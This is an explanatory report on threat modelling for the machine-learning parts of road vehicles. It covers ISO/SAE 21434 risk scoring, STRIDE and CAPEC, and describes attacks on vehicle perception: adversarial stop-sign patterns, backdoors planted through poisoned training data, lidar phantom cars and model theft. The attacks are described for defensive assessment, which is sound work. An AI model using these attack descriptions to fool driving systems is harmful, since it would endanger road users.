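# Security threat modelling for the AI components of road vehicles

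## The AI parts of a road vehicle and where an attacker can reach them

Threat modelling means working out systematically what in a system is worth attacking, who could attack it, how, and with what harm. It takes extra work for newer road vehicles because much of their driving software now relies on machine learning. This software learns its behaviour from large collections of examples, while older software follows rules written by a programmer. Cars, vans, trucks and buses use machine learning to recognise lanes, signs and people, to work out their own position and, increasingly, to choose what to do next. Analysts need to know what the software does and where its inputs come from before they can identify where an attacker might reach it.

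### One moment of driving

A van is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street as a pedestrian walks towards a crossing ahead. Engineers usually split the van's response into perception, planning and control. Dede, Naydenov and colleagues describe these steps in detail in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report from the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA and its Joint Research Centre. They worked mostly from published research because manufacturers release little about what is inside the cars they sell.

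The first parts are the sensors. Cameras are cheap and capture colour and texture out to about 100 metres, but they measure distance poorly and work less well in fog, rain and darkness. Lidar, which times reflected laser pulses, measures distance precisely out to about 200 metres but does not detect colour, so it cannot tell a red traffic light from a green one. Radar works in bad weather and measures relative motion, but its sideways resolution is poor. Ultrasonic sensors detect objects within two metres. A satellite positioning (GNSS) receiver gives the van's location, and an inertial measurement unit tracks its acceleration and rotation without an outside signal.

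Perception identifies objects in these streams. A detector draws a box around the pedestrian and labels it, while a segmentation model labels each pixel as a category such as road, pavement or vehicle. Almost all of this runs on convolutional neural networks, which pass the image through layers of small filters learned from data. The final layer scores each category the network was trained to recognise, and the highest-scoring category becomes the label. This design does not require the network to include a category for "none of these". A tracker then links the pedestrian from one frame to the next and estimates heading and speed.

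Sensor fusion combines the camera, lidar and radar results into one estimate of the surroundings. Localisation estimates the van's own position by matching sensor readings and satellite fixes against a detailed stored map. Self-driving cars rely on fusion more heavily than other robots do because they need to know which lane they are in, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor attacks that draws on 121 papers.

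Prediction estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. Planning has three layers, which choose a route through the road network, a behaviour (slow down, let the pedestrian cross) and an exact path and speed. Control then operates the steering, accelerator and brakes, continuously correcting any difference between the planned speed and the van's actual speed.

In 2021, Dede and colleagues found that machine learning in this chain was used mostly for perception. Route planning used classical graph search, learned motion planners were too immature for commercial cars, and nobody had deployed learned control in them. In *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, Fernández Llorca and colleagues (2025) report that AI plays a predominant role in localisation, perception, planning and the interface with people in and around the vehicle, a somewhat smaller one in control, and an occasional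 one in supervising the system. Neither group counted parts in production vehicles, so the comparison is loose. Still, an analysis that assumes a hand-written planner behind a learned camera system is probably out of date for the more automated vehicles.

The chain matters to an attacker because errors pass from one stage to the next and change on the way. Zhang and colleagues describe a phantom car that an attacker creates with false laser returns. At medium range, the phantom is too far away to make the vehicle brake hard. But if the attacker sustains it over many frames and makes it move, the tracker accepts it as a vehicle, the prediction step extends its motion into the path ahead, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision. Fusion may also override the false reading with data from other sensors, in which case the attack has no effect.

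### When one network replaces several steps

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes the modular chain as the predominant architecture today. Fixed interfaces between modules let engineers verify and update one module without re-verifying the others. This benefit weakens as the modules become more interdependent. Prediction and planning increasingly depend on each other, since what a pedestrian does depends on what the vehicle does. Values that are each permissible at the interface can then combine to produce bad behaviour.

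An end-to-end system maps raw sensor data directly to control signals. Developers can train the whole system at once, whereas a modular system passes errors from early stages to later ones. But an end-to-end system is harder for a security analyst to inspect, because it may not produce the explicit list of detected objects that engineers can log and check against the radar in a modular system. *AD$^2$* (2026) notes that most attack studies target modular systems, and that those on end-to-end driving often assume the attacker has an unrealistic amount of inside knowledge.

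Some experimental driving systems add a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of security in robots and other AI systems with bodies, points out that, in general, perception in vision-language models also involves interpreting what a scene means. In a driving system with such a model, written words in the street become an input to the driving decision, which they are not with a plain object detector.

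### Who is driving

The harm from a wrong output depends on whether a person is supervising the vehicle and can correct it. The industry describes this division of work using standard J3016 from the engineering society SAE International, which defines six levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). SAE International classes levels 1 and 2 as driver support, which includes lane centring, adaptive cruise control, or both at once. According to its chart of the levels, the person in the driver's seat is driving whenever these features are on, even with their feet off the pedals. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving. At level 3 a human remains as a backup. At level 4 the system needs no human backup under certain conditions, as in a local driverless taxi, and at level 5 it needs none anywhere.

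SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns a level to the feature that is running at the time, so the same van can be at level 2 on one road and level 0 on the next. The levels describe the role a driver is supposed to play, whatever the driver is actually doing. Someone who ignores the road while using cruise control still counts as the driver. An analyst who writes "the driver will notice" next to a level 2 feature is therefore assuming that the driver is paying attention, which the level does not guarantee.

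Automatic emergency braking falls outside the automation levels because it acts only briefly. It can still brake hard in response to a sensor reading, and vehicles at any level can have it, so a threat model based only on automation level would miss a component worth attacking. Traffic sign recognition is fairly harmless when it only shows the sign to the driver on a head-up display, an example Ullrich and colleagues mention. A false speed limit would then put a wrong number on the display, but the same error could set the speed of a driverless taxi.

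### The chain that runs over months

A second, much slower chain of steps produces the van's pedestrian detector. Companies send out vehicles to record driving, and Dede and colleagues describe millions of kilometres, some of them in simulators. People or tools then label the recordings by marking each boxed object as, for example, a cyclist or a van. Labelling is slow and expensive, which is one reason developers enlarge their datasets with randomly altered copies of existing images.

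Next, in training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs fit the labelled examples. Many developers start from a network that another firm has trained, so the supply chain includes trained models as well as data and chips. Developers then test the network on recordings held back from training. The model goes into vehicles at the factory or later through an over-the-air update, which sends new software to cars over a mobile data link. Developers can use new recordings from the road to build the next version.

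A compromise anywhere in this chain can reach every vehicle that receives the model. The testing stage offers limited protection because an ordinary test measures only what Fernández Llorca and colleagues call benign accuracy, which is how well a model performs when nobody is interfering. They distinguish this from adversarial accuracy, which is how well it performs under attack. A model can score very well on an ordinary test and still fail completely against an attacker.

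### Attacking a computer that works correctly

Ordinary software security tries to keep intruders out of the computer by checking that the code is genuine, fixing programming errors and controlling who may log in. Even if all of this works in the van, a few stickers on a stop sign could cause its software to label the sign "speed limit". The camera would still record the sign accurately, stickers included, and the processor would carry out every instruction correctly. The error would be in the millions of parameters that implicitly encode what a stop sign looks like, rather than in a rule written by a programmer.

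This is an evasion attack: an input crafted so that an already trained model misreads it. In the usual formulation, for a model $f$ and an image $x$, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ such that

$$f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$$

while a person looking at $x+\delta$ would notice nothing, or nothing alarming. On a real street the change also has to survive different distances, angles and light, which is a good deal harder than altering a file.

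Poisoning attacks happen before deployment, when the attacker tampers with training data or the training process so that the resulting model misbehaves. One kind of poisoning plants a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The US standards institute NIST (2025) also separates the training stage from the deployment stage in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and lists control over labels, model parameters or training code among the poisoner's possible means.

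Spoofing, the third term, means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real, such as laser pulses that imitate an echo or a radio transmission that imitates a satellite. Spoofing need not involve machine learning. For example, a counterfeit signal can make a satellite receiver compute the wrong position even though its arithmetic is correct. The phantom car combines spoofing with deceiving a machine learning model, since the attacker spoofs the lidar to produce a pattern that the detector will take for a vehicle.

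Manufacturers apparently cannot patch susceptibility to evasion the way they patch other flaws. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe it as inherent in how these models function, and warn that many proposed defences stop particular attacks but give a false sense of security about the rest. According to NIST, the widely used AI algorithms have no security proofs like those for parts of modern cryptography, so defenders adopt what seems to work in practice.

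Fernández Llorca and colleagues also report a sceptical view that many AI engineers see evasion as more of a performance problem than a security problem, and that conventional vulnerabilities appear to be more common in practice. This seems a fair description of today's incidents, but it is a weaker reason for leaving evasion out of a threat model. Snow can also hide part of a stop sign, but an attacker can choose to put a sticker where it does the most damage.

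How well an attacker can choose that spot depends on what they know. Dede and colleagues give the standard distinction between white-box, black-box and grey-box attackers. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters and sometimes its training data. A black-box attacker has only examples of inputs and outputs, or the ability to submit inputs and observe the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the family of models in use. Researchers mostly study the white-box case because it is convenient. Secrecy gives production cars some protection, but it is limited because anyone can buy or hire the car, and because crafted inputs often transfer between similar models. An attacker can therefore build a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge and try the result on the real target.

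### The ways in, and what the analyst produces

Put the two chains side by side and an attacker has four places to enter.

1. Sensors. The attacker alters the scene or sends false signals into cameras, lidar, radar or ultrasonic sensors. This requires no access to the vehicle's computers.
2. Position and map. False satellite signals or a manipulated map lead the vehicle to a wrong estimate of where it is, or of what the road ahead looks like.
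3. Radio links. V2X messages between vehicles carry position, speed and braking status, and other links connect vehicles to roadside equipment, pedestrians' phones and the internet. In collaborative perception, vehicles share sensor data or detected objects, and a lie from one vehicle can enter another's picture of the road. The same links can also offer a conventional way into the computers.
4. Training data and models. The attacker works on the slow chain, through the recordings, the labels, a supplier's model or the update.

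The analyst then records the analysis in a fixed form, following the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) procedure in the vehicle standard ISO/SAE 21434. An asset is a part, function or piece of data whose compromise would cause harm, such as the van's pedestrian detector. The damage scenario in this case is that the van fails to brake and hits someone. The threat scenario states which security property is lost and how. Here, the detector's output loses its integrity because someone has manipulated the scene. An attack path lists the steps that would bring this about, and an attack feasibility rating records how easy they are.

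Vehicle makers use the threat model to decide which defences to build and which risks to accept. Parts suppliers and AI developers also need it, and Dede and colleagues wrote for all of them, along with regulators, standards bodies and national authorities. These groups have to pass the work to one another because none of them sees the whole chain. The camera software supplier may know exactly how often a sticker fools its detector, but whether the van then hits anyone depends on the radar, the fusion software and the planner, which may come from other companies.

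## Threat analysis and risk assessment step by step

ISO and SAE International published ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, in 2021. Its threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) procedure leads from assets, scenarios and attack paths to a risk value and a decision on what to do about the risk. ISO charges for the standard, so the point values below come from *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026), which reproduces its example scales.

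Much of the procedure is older than the standard. Czekster (2025), in *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues*, traces it to EVITA, a project that in 2009 adapted a general method for evaluating computer security to vehicle electronics. As a result, the scales are still based on the assumption that an attacker has to get into a computer.

### Assets, damage and threats

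The analyst first lists the assets and the property of each that needs protecting. This is usually integrity (nobody has altered it), availability (it works when needed) or confidentiality (nobody has read it without permission). *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) lists six assets for a camera-based perception module: the integrity of the sensor data, the behaviour of the network, its outputs, the computer it runs on, its configuration and calibration data, and the pipeline for training and updating the model.

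The analyst rates each damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe in each of four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. A van that stops at the kerb and will not move might rate negligible for safety and major for operation. Breier and Hou warn against rating the technique instead of the consequence, since even a sophisticated laboratory attack has a low impact if the asset is unimportant.

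The threat scenario then names only the lost property, such as the integrity of the sign-recognition output. The method, such as using an adversarial sticker, belongs in an attack path. Techniques change from year to year, and with this wording analysts can add every new technique that leads to the same loss under the same scenario. Analysts often use a checklist such as STRIDE, which sorts threats by type, to see whether they have missed any.

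### Attack paths and attack trees

Analysts often draw attack paths as an attack tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it as branches. Some branches are alternatives. Others need several steps to succeed together. For a van that should halt at a stop sign, a small tree might look like this:

- Goal: the van enters the junction without stopping
  - The model gives the sign the wrong label
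    - A printed pattern on the sign makes the trained model misread it
    - Poisoned training data plants a backdoor, *and* someone puts the trigger on the sign
  - The model sees no sign
    - Someone covers or removes the sign
  - The label is right but the planner receives a different one
    - Someone breaks into the vehicle's internal network, *and* alters the message

The tree puts attacks on the AI next to conventional ones. This guards against a common mistake, in which an analyst who knows about adversarial patterns may go straight to testing the model and miss an easier conventional attack. There seems to be a similar risk with hardware. Breier and Hou reviewed ten published attacks on automotive components and found that seven used a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, while only four attacked a cryptographic computation.

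### Rating the effort

Each path receives an attack feasibility rating of very low, low, medium or high. The standard leaves the method open and gives three examples. The most detailed one, the attack-potential method, adds up points for five kinds of effort:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day 0; up to 1 week 1; up to 1 month 4; up to 6 months 17; longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
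| Knowledge of the item | public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

More points mean a harder attack, so a sum of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Elapsed time includes the time needed to find the weakness and to develop and apply the attack. Window of opportunity covers how much access to the target the attacker can get and for how long.

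The attack-vector method rates an attack only by where it comes from. The rating is high for an attack over a network, medium for one over an adjacent connection, low for one that needs local access, and very low for one that needs physical access.

The remaining example method borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scheme for scoring software flaws. It multiplies four weights,

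$$E = 8.22 \cdot V \cdot C \cdot P \cdot U$$

where $V$ stands for the attack vector, $C$ for the complexity of the attack, $P$ for the privileges the attacker needs and $U$ for whether a user has to do something. A value of 1.05 or less means very low feasibility. Breier and Hou point out that a physical vector has a weight of only 0.20, so that $E$ cannot exceed 0.91 even if everything else favours the attacker. For comparison, $E$ can reach 3.89 for a network attack. Both of the simpler methods therefore rate every physical path as very low, however weak the part.

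### Risk value and treatment

The analyst combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, for example by looking it up in a matrix. Several paths may lead to the same threat scenario $t$. The standard's example rule is to let the easiest one count:

$$\varphi(t) = \max_{P} \varphi(P)$$

Here $\varphi(P)$ is the feasibility rating of path $P$. Averaging the ratings would make little sense, because an attacker can take the easiest path however difficult the others are.

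The manufacturer then avoids, reduces, shares or retains the risk. For the stop sign, it could avoid the risk by not letting the van drive itself on streets with such signs, or reduce it by checking the camera's reading against a stored map. It could also share the risk with a supplier by contract, or retain it and change nothing. When the manufacturer shares a risk, or retains one based on certain assumptions, it records its reasons as a cybersecurity claim, which it can monitor. For AI components, this record may be the most useful part of the documentation, because so many of the ratings turn out to be assumptions.

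### Two attacks on one van, with numbers

All the ratings in this example are illustrative, not measurements of a real vehicle. Suppose the van drives itself at level 4, with no human backup. It recognises stop signs by camera alone, with no map entry to check them against, and brakes for any vehicle its lidar detector reports in its lane.

In the printed attack, the asset is the sign-recognition output and the property is its integrity. The damage scenario is that the van enters a junction without stopping and another vehicle hits it from the side. We assume that people could die, so the safety impact is severe. The financial impact is moderate, the operational impact major and the privacy impact negligible. The overall impact is the highest of these four ratings, which is severe.

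In the lidar attack, the asset is the list of objects from the lidar, and the property is again integrity. In the damage scenario, the van brakes hard for a phantom car on a fast road and the driver behind runs into the van. We assume this causes serious injuries but no deaths, so the safety impact is major. The financial and operational impacts are moderate and the privacy impact is negligible, so the overall impact is major.

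Each attack appears twice below, once for the first attacker, who has to invent it, and once for a follower, who copies a published method. For the printed attack, we assume the first attacker needs several months and expert skill to find a pattern that works from a moving vehicle, while a follower only needs to print it and walk to the sign. For the lidar attack, we assume both need expert skill and purpose-built equipment and have to be at the roadside as the van passes. Knowledge of the van counts as public in every case, because anyone can buy one and study it.

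| | Printed pattern, first attacker | Printed pattern, follower | Lidar phantom, first attacker | Lidar phantom, follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 17 | 0 | 17 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Sum | 24 | 1 | 34 | 18 |
| Feasibility | low | high | very low | medium |
| Impact | severe | severe | major | major |
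| Risk value | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Breier and Hou report that in the standard's example matrix, very low feasibility gives a risk of 2 for severe impact and 1 for major impact, and that the risk for major impact can reach 4. For the last row, the example also assumes that the other cells rise by one with each step up in feasibility.

The printed pattern is the bigger risk in both versions, but the risk values are sensitive to the estimates behind them. If the first attacker finds a pattern in one month instead of six, elapsed time falls from 17 points to 4 and the sum falls to 11. Feasibility then rises from low to high, and the risk from 3 to 5, because of one guess about how fast the attacker works. For the lidar follower, rating the window of opportunity as difficult instead of moderate brings the sum to 24 and the risk down to 2. If somebody starts selling ready-made kits, so that a proficient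 person with specialised equipment can carry out the attack, the sum is 12 and the risk is 4.

The easiest-path rule changes the picture again. A person with a bin bag can cover the stop sign. That takes no expertise and scores one point, so the threat scenario rates high whether or not anybody has ever published a pattern. Breier and Hou have a formal version of this argument, which they call dominance. A path $P'$ dominates a path $P$ if it can cause all the same damage and is no harder on any of the five factors:

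$$C(P') \supseteq C(P) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbf{v}(P') \leq \mathbf{v}(P)$$

Here $C$ is the set of damage scenarios a path can cause, and $\mathbf{v}$ is the path's list of factor levels. As long as the easier path exists, the harder one cannot raise the risk. If the manufacturer removes the easier path, it has to look at the harder one again. A map entry for the stop sign would protect against the bin bag, and probably against the printed pattern too.

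The bin bag argument is a good reason not to spend the whole security budget on defending against adversarial patterns, but it is weaker than it looks. A passer-by will soon notice a covered sign and remove the bag, while a pattern that looks like graffiti might stay for months and affect every van with that model. None of the five factors directly measures how long a manipulation goes unnoticed.

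### Where machine learning strains the procedure

AI components add unusual assets to the list. The *AI Threat Ontology* (2022) from ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications and related technology, counts what a machine learning system has learned as an asset in its own right. Its successor, *AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), treats training data as a core asset, including data that developers use to retrain a model after deployment, so compromising the data means compromising the system. An analyst who draws the boundary of the assessment around the van would leave out the labelling contractor's server, which may be where the attack happens.

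Model weights also need confidentiality for more than commercial reasons. ETSI notes that an attacker may steal a model to prepare an evasion or poisoning attack. The theft does not itself harm road users, but it turns a black-box attacker into a white-box one. Breier and Hou apply the same reasoning to cryptographic keys, where disclosure has a safety impact only if the key opens a path to a safety-relevant function. An analyst who treats the weights as a trade secret with only a financial impact therefore overlooks the attacks that their theft makes possible.

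The attack-vector method rates feasibility by whether the attacker uses a network, an adjacent connection, local access or physical access. A sticker on a sign thirty metres from the van fits none of these categories, because the attacker never breaks into the vehicle. The printed attack rates very low with a risk of 2 if the analyst chooses physical, and medium with a risk of 4 if the analyst chooses adjacent. The same change raises the lidar attack's risk from 1 to 3. Neither choice is obviously wrong, which is a good reason not to use this method here.

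The attack-potential method works better, but window of opportunity was already its weakest factor. According to Breier and Hou, Greiner and colleagues found that analysts in the industry interpret this factor in very different ways, and Kamtam and colleagues found that it does not distinguish remote from physical attacks. For a hardware attack, the window depends on who the attacker is. An owner has unlimited access to their own car, while a thief would have to remove a control unit and put it back unnoticed. For an attack on a road sign, the attacker's identity makes almost no difference, because everyone has the same access to the street.

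An attack also becomes much easier to carry out once it has been published. Breier and Hou show this for an electromagnetic fault attack on a control unit's start-up or update check. The attack scores 27 points (very low feasibility) for the first attacker, but 11 points (high feasibility) for a follower who owns the vehicle or has a spare unit. The hardware is the same in both cases. Smart card evaluators rate discovering an attack separately from repeating it, but ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction. Breier and Hou recommend rating the follower because vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade and methods spread in that time.

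ETSI's *Method and pro forma for Threat, Vulnerability, Risk Analysis (TVRA)* (2025) also requires evaluators to consider what happens once a weakness becomes public and later attackers can exploit it without repeating the analysis. This seems the right default for printed patterns, which anybody can copy as a file. It may be somewhat too pessimistic for a manufacturer that retrains its sign model every few months, because a pattern that fooled the old version may not fool the new one. The manufacturer would have to test that before relying on it.

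Finally, success is a probability. A stolen password either works or it does not, but a printed pattern may work in some light, at some distances and on some approaches. None of the five factors records this. Breier and Hou put the repeatability of a hardware fault under elapsed time, because an attacker who fails has to try again. That suits the lidar attack, where somebody has to stand at the roadside for each attempt. It suits the printed pattern badly, because the attacker can go home. If a pattern works with probability $p$ on each passing van, independently of the others, the chance that it fools at least one of $n$ vans is

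$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $n = 50$, again as an illustration, this comes to about 92%. The independence assumption may not hold, because the vans share a model and approach the same sign from the same direction, so perhaps all of them misread it or none does. Misreading the sign also does not necessarily lead to a collision. Still, a laboratory success rate of 5% could look reassuring in a report but understate the risk on a busy street.

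The uncertainty also affects testing. ETSI observes that an analyst cannot expect a machine learning system to give a single, testable output for a given input, so small variations could hide a deliberate alteration. Breier and Hou also cite a study of machine learning models in automated driving, in which Schröder and Breier measured damage and the attacker's effort with separate indicators. The study concluded that no single value can express the effort, which is awkward because the next step of the procedure needs one.

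### The same accident under four standards

A van can fail to detect a pedestrian even when no one has attacked it, and different standards cover such failures.

| Standard | Edition | What it deals with | Example for the van |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | Functional safety: faults in electrical and electronic systems | The camera's circuit board fails |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Performance limits: hazards with nothing broken | Low sun washes out the image |
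| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | AI safety: errors that come from an AI component and how developers built it | The training data contained few people in wheelchairs |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | 2021 | Cybersecurity: deliberate attack | Somebody places a printed pattern in the scene |

Czekster lists the same editions for ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434, and Breier and Hou still used the 2021 edition of ISO/SAE 21434 in 2026. Pavlitska and colleagues date ISO/PAS 8800 to 2022, which seems to be a mistake. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Pavlitska and colleagues consider ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning.

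The ISO 26262 counterpart to TARA is the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). It rates how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault matters (exposure), and whether the driver or others could still prevent the harm (controllability). These ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how strict the development has to be, with D as the strictest level.

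The exposure rating translates worst to security. Low sun at a junction with a pedestrian crossing may be rare, and a safety engineer can rely on that, but an attacker can wait for it. Safety measures against random faults also do not necessarily stop deliberate ones. Breier and Hou mention that researchers disturbed ASIL D microcontrollers with injected faults, even though these microcontrollers run each calculation on two processor cores and compare the results.

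The boundaries in the table are less clear in practice. A model that misreads a dirty sign will often misread a maliciously altered one, and better training may help with both. But a test under one standard does not count as a test under another, because accuracy on benign inputs is weak evidence of accuracy on adversarial ones.

### Proposed extensions for AI

ETSI has added AI to its own risk method, which is similar to TARA and used in many industries. The method calculates risk as impact times likelihood, each on a scale from 1 to 3. According to ETSI's 2022 report, the impact stays the same if the system does the same job with or without AI, because a failure does the same harm, but it probably changes if AI gives the system a new purpose. ETSI also warned that embedding AI can worsen each of the five likelihood factors (knowledge, time, expertise, opportunity and equipment), but did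 not quantify the effect.

The rule about impact is sensible but easy to misuse. If a neural network replaces a hand-coded sign reader and also takes over speed control, the job has changed and the analyst has to rate the damage again.

The 2025 edition of ETSI's risk method lists datasets as significant assets and notes that an AI asset can change its behaviour. In its one paragraph of guidance on assessing AI systems, ETSI advises analysts to break the system down like any other, then consider how likely it is to change over time and how learned behaviour would alter the risk. In effect, this means repeating the assessment, which is useful for a van whose model changes with every update, but it doesn't help analysts choose the scores. ETSI also warns that its metrics can understate attacks that take years to develop. Its example is from cryptography, but the elapsed-time scale can lead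 to the same error for AI. In December 2025 ETSI added a separate part to the method, *Vulnerability Assessment extension for TVRA* (2025).

Pavlitska and colleagues stay closer to the vehicle standards. They apply HARA and TARA side by side to one camera-based perception module, for vehicles at level 3 or 4, and organise both analyses around five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalisation, heavy computing demands, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. For each weakness, they list what could go wrong by accident and how an attacker could exploit it. For example, slow processing is a hazard because the vehicle may brake too late, and a threat because an attacker could use flickering lights to slow the processing further.

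Their ratings use three levels instead of the standard's four. A sticker that makes the network detect an empty road where there is a vehicle gets a high impact rating. Its feasibility is rated medium because the attacker has to get physically close, and its risk is rated high. Poisoned training images are rated high for feasibility, because of "easy injection", and also high for risk. An object with an impossible shape is rated low for feasibility, because monitoring could detect it, and medium for risk.

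The joint table is useful because it lets safety and security engineers see that they are worrying about the same weakness. However, each rating is supported by only a phrase, and "easy injection" does not describe every dataset. An outsider would find it much harder to plant images in recordings from a company's own test vehicles than in pictures from the web. Pavlitska and colleagues also exclude the training and update pipeline because they consider it an asset that the weaknesses do not directly affect, but they then rate a poisoning attack that goes through it. An analyst who uses their table should include the pipeline.

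Benyahya (2024), in *An Enhanced Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, argues that existing versions of TARA are not ready to use and do not adequately address vehicles at automation levels 4 and 5. Her version, TARA 2.0, which she tested in a proof of concept, adds the automation level as a factor, analyses privacy threats in more detail and makes the role of expert judgement visible. Adding the automation level is sensible because the same misread sign matters more when nobody is driving. Recording expert judgements openly lets other people find the one that changed the result, although it does not make the judgements themselves more accurate.

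None of these proposals settles who has to prove that a model resists attack. Breier and Hou's answer for hardware could also apply to models. They argue that rating a hardware step as hard is in effect a claim that the part resists attack, whether or not anyone has checked. Depending on the impact and on how far a successful attack would spread, their method lets the manufacturer argue for this claim, requires supporting documents, or requires a test. The strictest level applies when the impact is major or severe and the attack reaches beyond one vehicle. Until the manufacturer provides the required evidence, the analyst gives no credit for resistance and rates the attack as if a follower were carrying it out.

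They do not apply the rule to neural networks, and evidence for a model would be harder to collect because a test covers only the attacks the testers thought of. But the printed pattern fits the conditions closely, since the impact is severe and every van uses the same model. Under such a rule, the manufacturer would have to give the attack a risk of 5 and could claim a risk of 3 only after testing the model.

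## Threat catalogues and the approval rules that rely on them

Analysts using the TARA procedure can only rate attacks that somebody has thought of, so they check their work against lists of known threats. These lists range from a handful of categories to hundreds of entries. One of them, Annex 5 of UN Regulation No. 155, has legal force. Where the regulation applies, as in the European Union, an authority must refuse to approve a vehicle type if the manufacturer has not considered every threat in the annex. None of these lists was written specifically for the AI components of vehicles, and each has different gaps.

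### The six STRIDE categories

STRIDE is a checklist from Microsoft, named after the initials of six types of threat. For each part of a system and each flow of data between parts, the analyst asks whether each type of threat could occur. The first two columns below follow *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026). The third applies each type of threat to the pedestrian detector in the van from the earlier examples.

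| Category | Property lost | Example for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A device on the internal network poses as the camera and sends pictures of an empty road |
| Tampering | Integrity | Somebody alters the network's parameters, or the labels it learns from |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A labelling contractor denies having changed a batch of labels, and no log proves otherwise |
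| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A buyer copies the parameters out of the van's computer |
| Denial of service | Availability | Crafted scenes slow the network until it reports the pedestrian too late |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Code hidden in a model file runs with the full rights of the driving computer |

The checklist is useful because it includes a row for repudiation, which an analyst thinking about stickers and lasers would probably miss. Without a log, nobody could trace a poisoned dataset back to its source.

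A sticker on a stop sign is harder to classify, because it doesn't imitate another device or change any data inside the van. Tampering is the closest category, since its usual definition covers modifying something on a disk, on a network, in memory "or elsewhere", but another analyst might reasonably choose spoofing. The choice of category matters little as long as the sticker is on the list.

A more important limitation is that STRIDE describes what happens to information but not what happens on the road, which the analyst has to add through the damage scenarios. STRIDE also does not list attack methods. *Autonomous Vehicle Security* (Yousseef, Satam and colleagues, 2024) compares STRIDE with two other frameworks and recommends combining several of them.

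### From a category to an attack path

The Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC) provides the missing methods. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains this catalogue of more than 500 attack patterns. An entry can list the steps of the attack, the skill it requires, its likelihood and its typical severity.

Marques and colleagues put CAPEC into a database and linked each attack pattern to one or more STRIDE categories, using a mapping others had published. An analyst who has identified a spoofing threat can then look up the spoofing patterns and use their steps as the branches of an attack tree.

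The database was tested on a worked example from ISO/SAE 21434, a headlamp system in a car with Bluetooth. In the damage scenario, the lamps go out at night and the car hits a tree. The threat scenario is a spoofed "lamp off" request. On the attack path, the attacker takes over the navigation computer through Bluetooth, that computer sends false control signals, and a gateway forwards them to the switch. For the Bluetooth step, the database supplies CAPEC-668, in which the attacker weakens the encryption while two devices agree on a key. For a second threat scenario, denial of service, it supplies CAPEC-666, which overloads the Bluetooth software.

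This part of the method works well, because it replaces a vague step ("compromises the computer") with a documented one that a tester can try. The scoring is less convincing. It adds the likelihood of the attack $L$ and the skill required $S$,

$$F = L + S$$

where low counts as 1, medium as 3 and high as 5. A sum above 6 makes an attack "likely", and a sum from 3 to 6 makes it "possible". An attack that requires more skill therefore gets a higher feasibility score, which is the wrong way round. With medium likelihood, an attack that only an expert can carry out scores 8 and counts as likely, while one that needs little skill scores 4 and counts as merely possible.

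Marques and colleagues rate the risk of the spoofing attack at 3, compared with 4 in the standard's example, and suggest that their value may be more realistic. Both methods rate the risk of denial of service at 2, which Marques and colleagues take as a sign of consistency. But the skill scale runs in the wrong direction. If it were corrected, the denial-of-service attack would score 8 instead of 4, its risk would rise to 3, and the two methods would no longer agree.

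The method also takes the impact rating from the typical severity of the attack pattern. Breier and Hou warned against this mistake of rating the technique instead of its consequence. Weakened Bluetooth encryption has the same typical severity in CAPEC whether an attacker uses it to reach the headlamps or the radio. Analysts would do better to take the attack steps from CAPEC and rate feasibility and impact themselves.

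The headlamp system dims its beam when its camera detects oncoming cars, but neither attack path involves fooling the camera. The example therefore does not show how well CAPEC covers attacks on AI components.

### What a manufacturer must show at type approval

Type approval is the official certification a vehicle model needs before it may be sold. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adds cybersecurity requirements to type approval. It covers cars, buses, vans, trucks, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit, and the manufacturer must pass two assessments.

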